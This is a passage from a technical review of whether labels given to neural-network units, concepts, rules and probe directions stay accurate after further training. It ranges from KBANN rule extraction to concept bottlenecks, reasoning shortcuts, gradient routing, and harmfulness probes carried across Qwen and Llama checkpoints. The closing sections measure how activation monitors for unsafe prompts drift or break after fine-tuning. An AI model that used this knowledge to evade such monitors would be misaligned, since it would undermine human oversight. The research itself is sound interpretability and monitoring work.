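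The change also affects units higher in the network. A unit with the rule "D if A and E" now responds to different inputs, even if its own weights and bias have not changed.

### Extracting rules under the old names

*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes an extraction method called MofN, named after the rules it looks for, which have the form "A if at least M of these N conditions are true". For each hidden and output unit, the method groups links with similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then deletes groups that cannot affect whether the unit is active, or that never do so on the training examples. Next, it retrains the biases while holding the weights fixed. Finally, it writes each unit as a rule and simplifies the rule where possible.

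In one of their examples, a unit called Z has three links with weights of about 6.1, four with weights of about 1.1, and a bias of 10.9. If only one strong input is on, the weighted sum is at most 10.5, even with all four weak inputs on. Two strong inputs reach 12.2 by themselves. The weak links never affect whether the sum exceeds the bias, so MofN deletes them and prints "Z if 2 of A, C and F".

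For the unit that changed from "and" to "or", MofN would print "A if at least 1 of B and C". The method thus records the new definition, but under the old name, and it has no step that checks whether the name still fits.

Towell and Shavlik's method depended on the assumption that training does not significantly shift the meaning of units. They stated this openly in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) and wrote that examination of trained networks "validates" the assumption. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) was slightly more careful, stating that observation "suggests" it is valid. By 1993, Towell and Shavlik claimed only that meanings "usually are quite stable". They cited Sutton's argument as a reason to doubt that this holds in general and included large shifts in meaning among the limitations of their method.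 They thought the system should at least flag the affected rules for review.

None of these papers gives a survival rate, the number of units examined, or the criterion for a shift in meaning. "Usually" is therefore the impression of experts who knew these small networks well but whose method depended on whether the meanings survived.

Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, considered it an open problem to ensure that training does not break the link between a unit and its original name, as anyone who reuses the old names for extracted rules must do. Shavlik worried particularly about distributed representations, in which the network spreads a concept over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Koppel, Feldman and Segre (1994), in *Bias-Driven Revision of Logical Domain Theories*, objected that KBANN's networks do not preserve the structure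 of the original rules during revision, and proposed a rival method that keeps the rules in logical form throughout.

A system built by Katz also began as a network that matched a knowledge base, but to classify things faster, it grew new connections that bypassed the intermediate steps. According to Towell and Shavlik, it rapidly lost its resemblance to the rules.

### What became of the promoter rules

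The promoter data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. Before training, the rules recognised none of the promoters. Training could succeed only if some units became active on sequences that their rules had excluded.

This is far from the lazy training that favours survival, because the network starts out confidently wrong on half of its examples. Towell and Shavlik also made the early updates larger. They replaced the usual squared error with cross-entropy because squared error gives almost no gradient when an output is confidently wrong. If the correct output is 1 and the network gives 0.01, cross-entropy sends the output unit a gradient more than a hundred times larger. The larger gradients helped the networks learn, but they also exposed the labelled units to bigger changes.

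The rule for a promoter extracted after training on all 106 examples required only the minus-10 and minus-35 sites, and the conformation rules had disappeared. A program that revises rules directly also dropped them. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the biological hypothesis behind the conformation rules mattered less than its proponents had suggested.

The extracted rules don't show whether the label "conformation" survived training. The unit may have kept detecting its patterns while the rest of the network stopped using it, as with the invented French unit. Or training may have changed the unit itself so much that it no longer detected them. MofN would produce the same rules in both cases because it deletes links that make no difference.

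The minus-35 rules remained, but some became much looser. The original pattern CTTGAC had to match in all six places, which random DNA does at a given position about once in 4,096 sequences. The closest rule in the 1993 extraction requires any three of the five letters in C·TGAC, where the dot can be any letter, and random DNA matches it about once in ten sequences. The rules that Towell and Shavlik printed in 1991 for the same task require all five of these letters, which random DNA matches about once in 1,024 sequences. The definition of this one unit therefore drifted much further in the 1993 extraction than in the 1991 one. Another of the original patterns, TTG·CA, was unchanged in 1993.

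After training, the label "minus-35" is false if it meant "contains one of these four exact patterns", but it may have become more accurate if it meant "has a binding site about 35 letters before the gene". The units still look at the same stretch of DNA, and real promoters rarely match the textbook patterns exactly. A label that refers to something in the world can therefore stay correct after a change that would make a definition false.

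The extracted rules are also imperfect evidence about training, because MofN retrains the biases before producing the rules. In the example above, the change from "and" to "or" came from the bias, so some of the loosening could have happened during extraction.

### What accuracy and agreement leave out

Towell and Shavlik judged extracted rules by their accuracy on new examples and their agreement with the network, meaning how often the two gave the same answer. Besides promoters, they tested splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. They used 1,000 of the 3,190 available sequences, of which the original rules classified about 61% correctly.

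The extracted rules agreed with the network on 99% of the promoter training examples and 93% of the splice-junction training examples. On new promoter examples, the rules and the network did not differ in accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and the rules did better than those produced by methods that revise rules directly.

Neither accuracy nor agreement depends on the names in the extracted rules. If we swapped "minus-10" and "minus-35" everywhere in the rules, or replaced them with "X" and "Y", every sequence would get the same answer. A set of rules could therefore score 100% on both measures even if all of its intermediate labels were false.

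High agreement also overstates how closely the rules match the network. The network learned from the correct answers, and MofN used the same answers to adjust the rules, so the two would often agree simply because both were right. When the network misclassified a training example, the promoter rules gave the same wrong answer in only 10% of cases, and the splice-junction rules did so in 31%.

The experiment that came closest to testing meanings used the MONKS problems, artificial puzzles with known correct rules. There are 432 possible figures, described by six features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure is a "monk" if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it is a monk if exactly two of six listed conditions are true. Towell and Shavlik corrupted the correct rules, for instance by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary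 ones or swapping one for another. They built networks from the corrupted rules and trained them on larger and larger sets of examples, until the network and the rules extracted from it classified all 432 figures correctly or there were no more figures to add.

For the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules in four of five trials and added some useless conditions in the fifth. For the second, it found the correct rules in every case where the network learned the concept. But in seven of the 15 corrupted versions of the second problem, the network could not learn its training examples. Replacing a single required condition with an unnecessary one was enough to cause this. The network got stuck in a poor solution, whereas Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network with bad rules would behave like one that starts with no knowledge.

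So gradient descent can repair a damaged definition, at least if the damage isn't too severe. This is weaker evidence that labels survive, because the experimenters deliberately started with wrong definitions, and a definition that stayed unchanged would have been a failure. The MONKS rules also lead almost directly from the features to the final answer, and the training examples determine what the final answer means. The labels most at risk belong to intermediate units such as "contact", because no training example gives the correct value for them, although some present-day networks with built-in concepts do train on such values.

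A direct measurement would have taken little work. Each original rule is either true or false for any given sequence, so researchers could have compared each hidden unit with its rule before and after training and reported an F1 score for every label. For labels that refer to something in the world, they could also have compared the units with real binding sites marked by a biologist.

### When a term is missing

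Towell and Shavlik attributed the large shifts to gaps in the domain theory. If the theory lacks a term that the network needs, they argued, training modifies an existing term to cover the gap. In 1994 they added that this can force correct rules to change. Suppose the rules describe the minus-35 site correctly but omit another pattern that also marks promoters. To recognise promoters with that pattern, the network needs a unit that responds to it, and training may adapt the minus-35 unit because it already has a strong link to the units above. The unit's label would then be false, even though the original rules for the minus-35 site were correct.

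Sutton's formula suggests why most of the change would occur in the labelled units, since their outgoing weights start at 4 and those of spare units start close to zero. If a spare unit's outgoing weight is 0.01, the gradients for its incoming weights start well over a hundred times smaller than those for a labelled unit near its threshold.

However, the slope of the activation function limits the damage. A unit for a six-letter pattern has a bias of 22. If five of the letters match, the weighted sum is 20, which is close enough to the threshold for the unit to learn from the example. If only three match, the sum is 12, and the gradient is more than 2,000 times smaller for the same error signal. Training would therefore begin by making a unit respond to near misses, which is consistent with the looser patterns that MofN extracted from the promoter network.

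More data cannot always make up for a missing unit. Opitz and Shavlik (1997), in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, give an example with eight true-or-false inputs, where the rules contain only two of the correct theory's three ways to establish an intermediate conclusion. They trained a KBANN network on every possible example, and it still could not completely learn when the final conclusion was true.

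Tests on deliberately damaged promoter rules support the same conclusion. Towell and Shavlik found that adding randomly created rules had little effect on accuracy. Deleting rules did far more harm, and KBANN outperformed an ordinary network only when no more than about 10% of the rules were missing. In Shavlik's summary, KBANN is better at discarding wrong information than at discovering missing knowledge.

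These two kinds of error should also affect labels differently. Training can remove a superfluous rule just by shrinking the link that leads out of its unit, and the unit can go on responding to the same inputs. But some unit has to start responding to something new to make up for a missing rule. This suggests that labels are more likely to become wrong when a domain theory is incomplete than when it has superfluous rules, though the damage experiments measured accuracy and so don't test this prediction directly.

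### Ways to protect the labels

The simplest protection is to freeze a unit. KBANN lets the user mark a rule as "definitional", which prevents training from changing the corresponding unit's incoming weights or bias and the program from adding links to it. The splice-junction network contained such units. A natural candidate is a rule true by convention, such as the rule that the code Y stands for C or T.

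A frozen unit that takes its inputs directly from the data always responds the same way to the same example, so a label that describes this response stays accurate. A frozen unit higher up may respond differently after further training, because its inputs can change. Freezing either kind of unit does not ensure that the network will keep using its output.

A softer option is to penalise weights for leaving their starting values. Towell and Shavlik experimented with adding this term to the error:

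$$\lambda \sum_i \frac{(w_i - w_i^{0})^2}{1 + (w_i - w_i^{0})^2}$$

Here $w_i^0$ is the initial value of weight $w_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They thought the penalty's main benefit was that it made trained networks easier to interpret, though they did not use it in the experiments they reported in 1994.

The formula is a weak protection for labels. The penalty for each weight can never exceed $\lambda$, so one large change can be penalized less than several small ones. With $\lambda = 1$, moving four weights by 1 each adds a penalty of 2, while moving a single weight by 4 adds only 0.94. If the penalty covered biases as well, turning "and" into "or" would also add only 0.94. The penalty would tend to confine changes to a few places, which makes them easier to find but not necessarily less serious.

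Shavlik similarly recommended letting weights decay towards their initial values during training. Weights usually decay towards zero instead, which slowly weakens all the links, including those that carry the original rules. The 1993 experiments used a very gentle decay towards zero, multiplying every weight by 0.99999 after each example.

Another approach is to add spare units to the network, so that training is less likely to change what the labelled ones mean. The splice-junction rules lacked some intermediate terms that the task required, so Towell and colleagues added five unlabelled hidden units, each covering a stretch of 20 DNA letters and feeding into a single output. The error rate fell for both the network and the extracted rules. After training, they named each new unit after its stretch of DNA, as a placeholder until someone could work out its biological significance.

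They also checked whether training produced the same new units each time. They ran it ten times, with any two training sets sharing 89% of their examples. Of the 20 conditions in one run's rules, 14 reappeared in at least six of the other nine runs, and the other six reappeared in fewer. So for units that start without a meaning, a fair amount of variation between runs is normal even when the training data barely change. The group did not report whether the old units shifted less once the new ones were added.

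In *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Opitz and Shavlik (1993) warned that when a domain theory lacks rules, "training can corrupt the original rules, even those that were initially correct". Their program, TopGen, trains a KBANN network, uses the training examples to estimate how many false positives and false negatives each unit causes, and adds units where the errors seem to arise. It then trains the enlarged networks and repeats the process from the best one found so far.

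When an "and" unit is too often inactive when it should be active, TopGen places a new "or" unit above it and moves the old unit's outgoing links to the "or" unit. It then connects the "or" unit to both the old unit and another new unit that receives all the inputs. The old unit can keep its narrow definition while this other unit learns the missing cases. In the earlier example, A could still mean "B and C", and the "or" unit would have the broader meaning. If a unit is too often active, TopGen instead adds a condition to it. TopGen reduces the need for corruption but doesn't rule it out, because the original units remain trainable.

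*Dynamically adding symbolically meaningful nodes to knowledge-based neural networks*, the 1995 journal paper on TopGen, reports tests on four real-world problems and an artificial chess domain, which showed that it matters where the new units are added. Opitz (1995), in *An Anytime Approach to Connectionist Theory Refinement*, then developed Regent, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine parts of different networks. Opitz and Shavlik found that TopGen generalised better than KBANN, and Regent better than TopGen. These comparisons measured accuracy on new examples, so they don't show how many of the original rules stayed intact.

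Regent has one explicit safeguard against the change from "and" to "or". When it combines two networks, a unit can lose some of its links, and its old bias may be wrong for the links that remain. Regent therefore adjusts the bias so that the unit still computes its original "and" or "or". It then trains the new network by backpropagation, which can change the bias again.

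## Concepts built into modern networks

Towell and Shavlik never reported how many of KBANN's units still matched their rules after training. Several newer methods also give components a known meaning, and in some experiments researchers examined those components after further training. The methods differ in whether that training still rewards a component for keeping its meaning.

| Method | Where the component's meaning comes from | Does later training supervise the concept? |
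|---|---|---|
| Compiled network | A compiler turns a known program into weights | No, only the final answer |
| Concept bottleneck, joint training | Human labels for each concept | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck, sequential or independent training | Human labels for each concept | No, but the concept units no longer change |
| Neuro-symbolic model | Fixed rules that treat a unit's output as, say, a digit | No, only the final answer |
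| Gradient routing | Examples on one topic update only chosen weights | Yes, while the routing is on |

### Compiled transformers

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer can then carry out the program without any training. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used Tracr to build a small transformer that counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a string. The program marks the positions that hold an "a", selects them and counts them. An attention head in the compiled network does the selecting, so the label "attends to a's" is exactly true of that head before fine-tuning.

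Jain and colleagues then trained the network for 10,000 steps to count b's instead. In some runs, the numbers of a's and b's in the training strings were unrelated. In others, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by the same amount, so the network could answer correctly in training by counting a's and adding a constant. After training on these strings at a learning rate of 0.01, it scored 98.3% on new strings with the same difference but only 0.2% on strings without it. The head still attended to a's and gave b's almost no weight, and the network still relied on the number of a's, although it no longer output that number.

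The paper calls the added step a "wrapper". To locate it, the researchers looked for weights whose removal should improve performance on the old task, counting a's. If $L$ is the loss on that task, setting a weight $w$ to zero changes $L$ by roughly $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$, so they removed the weights for which $w\,\partial L/\partial w$ was largest. Removing a single weight raised the network's accuracy at counting a's by more than 60 percentage points. The pruned network still gave varied answers, so it wasn't just repeating one common count. The search used the correct answers to the old task, but one weight can hardly contain the ability to count, so most of that ability must have remained in the rest of the network.

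The label described the head less accurately when the numbers of a's and b's were unrelated. At the same learning rate, the network learned to count b's with 98.8% accuracy, and the head now attended to b's as well as a's. "Attends to a's" was still true but incomplete, and it would fail a test that requires the head to ignore other letters. At a learning rate of 0.1, the old attention pattern disappeared, and retraining on the old task at a lower rate did not restore it.

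Another compiled network found the fifth-largest letter in a string. An attention head in its first block ranked the letters, and a head in its last block read off the letter at the required rank. Fine-tuning the network to find a different rank should only require changing the last-block head. At a learning rate of 0.0001, only that head changed, and the network reached 91.1% accuracy on the new task. At 0.001, training distorted the ranking head and accuracy was only 28.5%. The counting head had stayed intact at a learning rate ten times higher. Jain and colleagues judged the heads by inspecting attention maps for a few strings, so these experiments show when a label can fail but don't measure how often labels survive.

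Similar tests used small transformers that had learned to count through ordinary training. Removing 5 to 15 units often brought back the ability to count a's, and linear probes could usually still recover the number of a's from the activations. The probes were refitted, so the information may have moved to a different direction.

The fine-tuned network relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps if b-counting had been common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison network that had only learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's. Even deliberately training the network to give wrong counts of a's barely slowed the recovery.

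The same pattern appeared in models with 91 million parameters that wrote children's stories. One fine-tuning procedure reduced the share of stories with a plot twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the comparison model. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites later evidence that fine-tuning can mask a base model's capabilities and that simple changes can reverse this masking. A quick recovery shows that something useful for the skill survived fine-tuning, but the components that support the skill may still have changed.

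Compiled networks can also deteriorate when the task stays the same. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compiled two standard graph search algorithms into graph neural networks, which pass information along the links between nodes. In the network for finding shortest paths, each node stores four numbers with known meanings: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own identity. Both networks had perfect accuracy before further training. Afterward, their average accuracy was about 81% and 82%, with large differences between runs depending on the order of the training examples. In the best runs, it was 98% and 100%.

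This is surprising, because a network that already gets everything right receives very little error signal. The optimiser may be partly responsible. Saldyt and Kambhampati generally trained with Adam, which can rescale tiny gradients into steps of normal size. Jain and colleagues avoided such optimisers because compiled transformers have so many zero weights that training tends to become unstable. They also added a little random noise to the weights before fine-tuning.

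Saldyt and Kambhampati also found that the loss rises more steeply around compiled weights than around learned ones, and the calculation needs all four of a node's numbers. Compiled networks may therefore be more fragile than networks that learned the same task. The stability test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which of the four numbers, if any, lost their meaning.

One remedy is to supervise the intermediate values too. *ALTA* (2024), which describes another compiler for transformers, does this by running the program on each input, recording its variables before and after certain layers, and training those layers to reproduce them. But when Saldyt and Kambhampati trained uncompiled networks on records of an algorithm's intermediate states, the networks predicted those states well only early on.

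### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. One part, $g$, turns an image into values for named concepts, such as "has wings". The other part, $f$, predicts the final class from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares three ways to train them. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict human concept labels, and $f$ learns to predict the class from the human labels themselves. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

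$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \lambda \sum_k \mathcal{L}_{C_k}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Y$ is the loss on the class, $\mathcal{L}_{C_k}$ is the loss on concept $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still trains with this loss. As $\lambda$ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training, and as it approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle units have no assigned meaning.

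On one of the two tasks in the 2020 paper, joint training had an error of 20%, compared with 24% for the other two methods. But joint training can change what the concept units respond to if that helps predict the class. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines leakage as the concept layer passing on information about the class that the concept labels do not contain.

Suppose sparrows and gulls are equally common in the training images, and none of the named concepts distinguishes them. The "has wings" unit gives 0.9 for both. If it gave 0.8 for gulls, it would still be correct on every bird at a threshold of 0.5, but $f$ could use the difference to distinguish the two species. The change raises the average concept loss by only about 0.06, since $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ and $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$, and it can lower the class loss by up to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Joint training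 would therefore favour the change unless $\lambda$ were above about 12. Even with a larger $\lambda$, a gap of 0.01 would raise the concept loss by only a tenth as much, and $f$ could use larger weights to amplify it.

After this change, the unit's AUC for "has wings" is still 1 if wingless objects get lower values. Its F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 is also 1. The label is true, but it leaves out something the network now uses the unit for.

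Leakage can occur even when $f$ does not influence $g$. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues first demonstrated it in joint training, and Mahinpei and colleagues later found it in sequential training. In both cases $f$ received graded values rather than a plain yes or no. A separately trained $g$ might be less confident about gulls' wings, and $f$ can use that difference as well.

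Joint training adds an incentive to create such differences. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that $f$ can then "shape" the concept values, which may lower concept accuracy, and that the values no longer reflect $g$'s real confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) rates independent training as best at preserving the concepts' meanings. Models trained this way tend to predict classes less well, partly because $f$ is trained on perfect concept labels but later receives $g$'s imperfect predictions.

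*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, then retraining the model. These shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class. If the retrained model still classifies images much better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes, its concept units must carry other information. A second test replaces a normally trained model's concept values with the true ones. Accuracy should drop if $f$ had been relying on anything else. The paper's new model accounts for how concepts depend on one another, which could in principle have made leakage worse, but neither test showed any sign of leakage.

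Supervising a concept during training thus helps keep its label accurate but may not stop the unit from acquiring a second use. None of the three training methods covers the common case in which a developer fine-tunes an entire finished bottleneck model on class labels alone. This amounts to setting $\lambda$ to zero, so the loss would not penalise changes in what a concept unit represents.

### Correct sums from wrong digits

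In a neuro-symbolic model, a network recognises concepts in an image and fixed rules calculate an answer from them. In the standard test, the network reads two images of handwritten digits, a rule adds the digits, and the only label in the training data is the correct sum. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) examines "reasoning shortcuts", in which a model reaches high accuracy using concepts with unintended meanings.

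*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a training set with only five digits and four different sums:

$$0+6=6, \qquad 4+6=10, \qquad 2+8=10, \qquad 4+8=12$$

Suppose the network reads every image of a 6 as some digit $t$. To get the sums right, it must then read 0 as $6-t$, 4 as $10-t$, 8 as $2+t$ and 2 as $8-t$. All of these are digits from 0 to 9 whenever $t$ is between 1 and 6. Six consistent readings therefore fit the training data perfectly, and five of them are wrong. Three of the six are:

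| Digit in the image | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading ($t=6$) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Shortcut with $t=5$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Shortcut with $t=1$ | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

With $t=5$, the network gets every training sum right but misreads every digit. The mistake shows only on a different problem. The network would give 8 for 2 + 4 and, if the rule were changed to multiplication, 5 for 0 × 6. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports such failures on sums with new digits and on multiplication.

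Another training example rules out shortcuts only if it sums two digits whose readings move in the same direction as $t$ changes. As $t$ rises, the readings of 0, 2 and 4 fall while those of 6 and 8 rise. Including 0 + 8 = 8 in the training data would therefore rule out no shortcuts, because $(6-t)+(2+t)$ is 8 for every $t$. Including 2 + 4 = 6 would rule out all of them, because $(8-t)+(10-t)$ equals 6 only if $t$ is 6. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that no such shortcut exists when the training data contains every pair of digits from 0 to 9.

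Even a full set of pairs is not enough if the answers contain too little information. If the training data says only whether each sum is odd or even, the network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and never make a mistake. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) found that models trained on this task tend to merge digits. It also concludes that the intended meanings are harder to obtain if the model must learn the rules as well as the concepts.

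The most direct protection is to label the concepts themselves. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes the whole problem to using final answers as a stand-in for the concepts during training. In the example above, labeling the 6s would be enough, since fixing $t$ fixes the other four digits. Other training sets need labels for particular concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses one with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine how the network reads 0 and 1, but leave three possible readings of 2, 3 and 4. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives an incorrect reading that fits these sums, with 2 read as 3, 3 as 2, and 4 as 3. The training answers can therefore guarantee some of the meanings assigned within a network while leaving others open.

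Most of this research is about which meanings a network learns, not whether a correct meaning survives further training. The four sums don't push a network away from the intended readings if it starts with them, but they also wouldn't correct it if other training shifted its readings to 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* comes closer to testing survival by training models on one task after another. Several standard methods mix in stored examples from earlier tasks to prevent forgetting. Models trained with these methods often ended up with a shortcut anyway, which makes sense because the stored sums are still ambiguous.

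### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets researchers choose which examples update which weights. The method, described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the error signal by a mask that depends on the example as the signal travels back through the network. It does not change how the network calculates its output. Where the mask is zero, the signal stops, so the example does not update any weights through that path.

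In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate decoder that received only the half for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

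The researchers also trained a language model with 303 million parameters, restricting updates from the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream across 13 layers. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that dimension. "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not routed them, so the dimension had acquired a broader meaning than the data chosen for it.

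Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Routing some examples to a region creates units that are useful for related examples too. Those units reduce the error on the related examples, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Absorption matters because developers can rarely label every document about a topic.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works with a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 units in each block for Spanish. Labelled Spanish text could update only these weights. For labelled English text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled text in either language could update all the weights.

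In one run, 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Labelled text maintained the routing throughout these runs, so they show that Spanish can stay confined to the reserved weights when some labels are missing, but not that it stays there without any labels.

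The closest Shilov and colleagues came to removing supervision was to turn off all the masks in a trained model and measure the gradients that new text produced. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text still produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the others. This fits Sutton's argument that gradient descent mostly changes the units that are already useful. It suggests that the reserved weights would continue to absorb new Spanish material, but would also change the most. The measurement captures a single moment, and Shilov and colleagues caution that a gradient's direction may matter more than its size.

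In another experiment, they did continue training without masks, but only after deleting the reserved weights. They removed biology this way from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on data that was half biology. The model took 350 steps to match the biology performance of a normally trained model, the same number as a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. After RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model, recovery took only 50 steps. The slow recovery is good evidence that little biology knowledge had been stored outside the deleted weights.

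Neither paper's main experiments test whether the weights reserved for biology would have kept that role if they had stayed in the network. Ordinary fine-tuning would leave them switched on for every subject, so text about other subjects could start to change them. In the bilingual model, English text produced gradients in the Spanish weights once the masks were off, although much weaker ones than Spanish text did.

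## Probes carried from one checkpoint to the next

In an ordinary language model, nobody decides in advance what a component will mean. A researcher who wants a direction for "harmful request" trains a linear probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then gives that label to the probe's weight vector. Testing whether the label still holds after the developer trains the model further requires applying the original probe without retraining it.

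### What refitted probes found in BERT

Several early studies used refitted probes on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and users usually fine-tuned for a single task. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that grammatical information remained readable after fine-tuning and that most of the change occurred in the top layers. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that fine-tuning could change probing accuracy substantially, but cautioned against treating such changes as gains or losses of linguistic knowledge. Zhou and Srikumar (2022), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning mostly moved groups of examples with different labels further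 apart in BERT's representation space while keeping the groups' rough arrangement.

These studies fitted their classifiers or clusters to the fine-tuned model itself. Such a classifier can score high even if a meaning has moved to a different direction, which would make the old label false. Refitted probes are more useful as a baseline for frozen probes, since they measure how well a frozen probe could have done on the same model.

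### One harmfulness probe, eight successors

In October 2026, Tsatsos published a direct test of frozen probes. It covers four base models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and one from Meta's Llama series. Each has two successors, DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's chat model. The probes separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the training data never included the type of prompt being tested.

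| Successor | Rotation | AUC on base model | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
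| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, while the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, rotated by 17° to 35°. The size of the rotation was a poor predictor of the change in AUC.

The last column shows that the refitted probe beat the frozen one on all eight successors, by 0.006 to 0.033 and by 0.020 on average. The frozen probe's scores changed little because further training had made safe and unsafe prompts easier to separate, which roughly offset the loss from using a direction that had since rotated slightly. Without that gain, the same rotation would probably have caused a visible drop.

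Tsatsos also checked whether distillation had moved the safety direction in particular, by comparing it with 38 control directions built the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of prompts into two arbitrary halves. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction rotated about as much as the directions from arbitrary divisions, and less than the direction for prompt length in every family. Correcting for sampling noise barely changed these results. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general by about 30°, with no sign that it affects the safety direction more than others.

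The measurements are imprecise because they rely on only 450 prompts. The confidence intervals for the distilled models reach down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that they are too narrow because any two of the eight tests share most of their training prompts. The agreement across four families is better evidence than any single figure, though all four used the same distillation recipe.

### What those probes pick out

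The probes performed worse on a second test set but were no less stable. This set came from OR-Bench, a benchmark with 655 toxic requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes reached an AUC of only 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models, and moving them to the successors changed the AUC by between −0.015 and +0.053.

Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that used only short sequences of characters in the prompt. On XSTest the text classifier reached 0.728, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and for Llama the probe's advantage shrank to 0.03. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips. The label "sounds harmful" may therefore fit these directions better than "is harmful". The frozen probes' success shows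 that whatever they detected in the base model stayed roughly in place, but it doesn't show that the original label was accurate.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench requests. Their AUC on this test set changed by no more than 0.042, so the scores seem to have shifted past a fixed threshold while largely keeping their order.

### A benchmark in which fine-tuning often broke the probes

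Duan (June 2026) found much larger losses in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. The benchmark starts with two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four types of probe. The probes detect harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations and, again using XSTest, whether a prompt is unsafe or only sounds alarming. Duan calls the XSTest probe "refusal-compliance", but its labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refused it.

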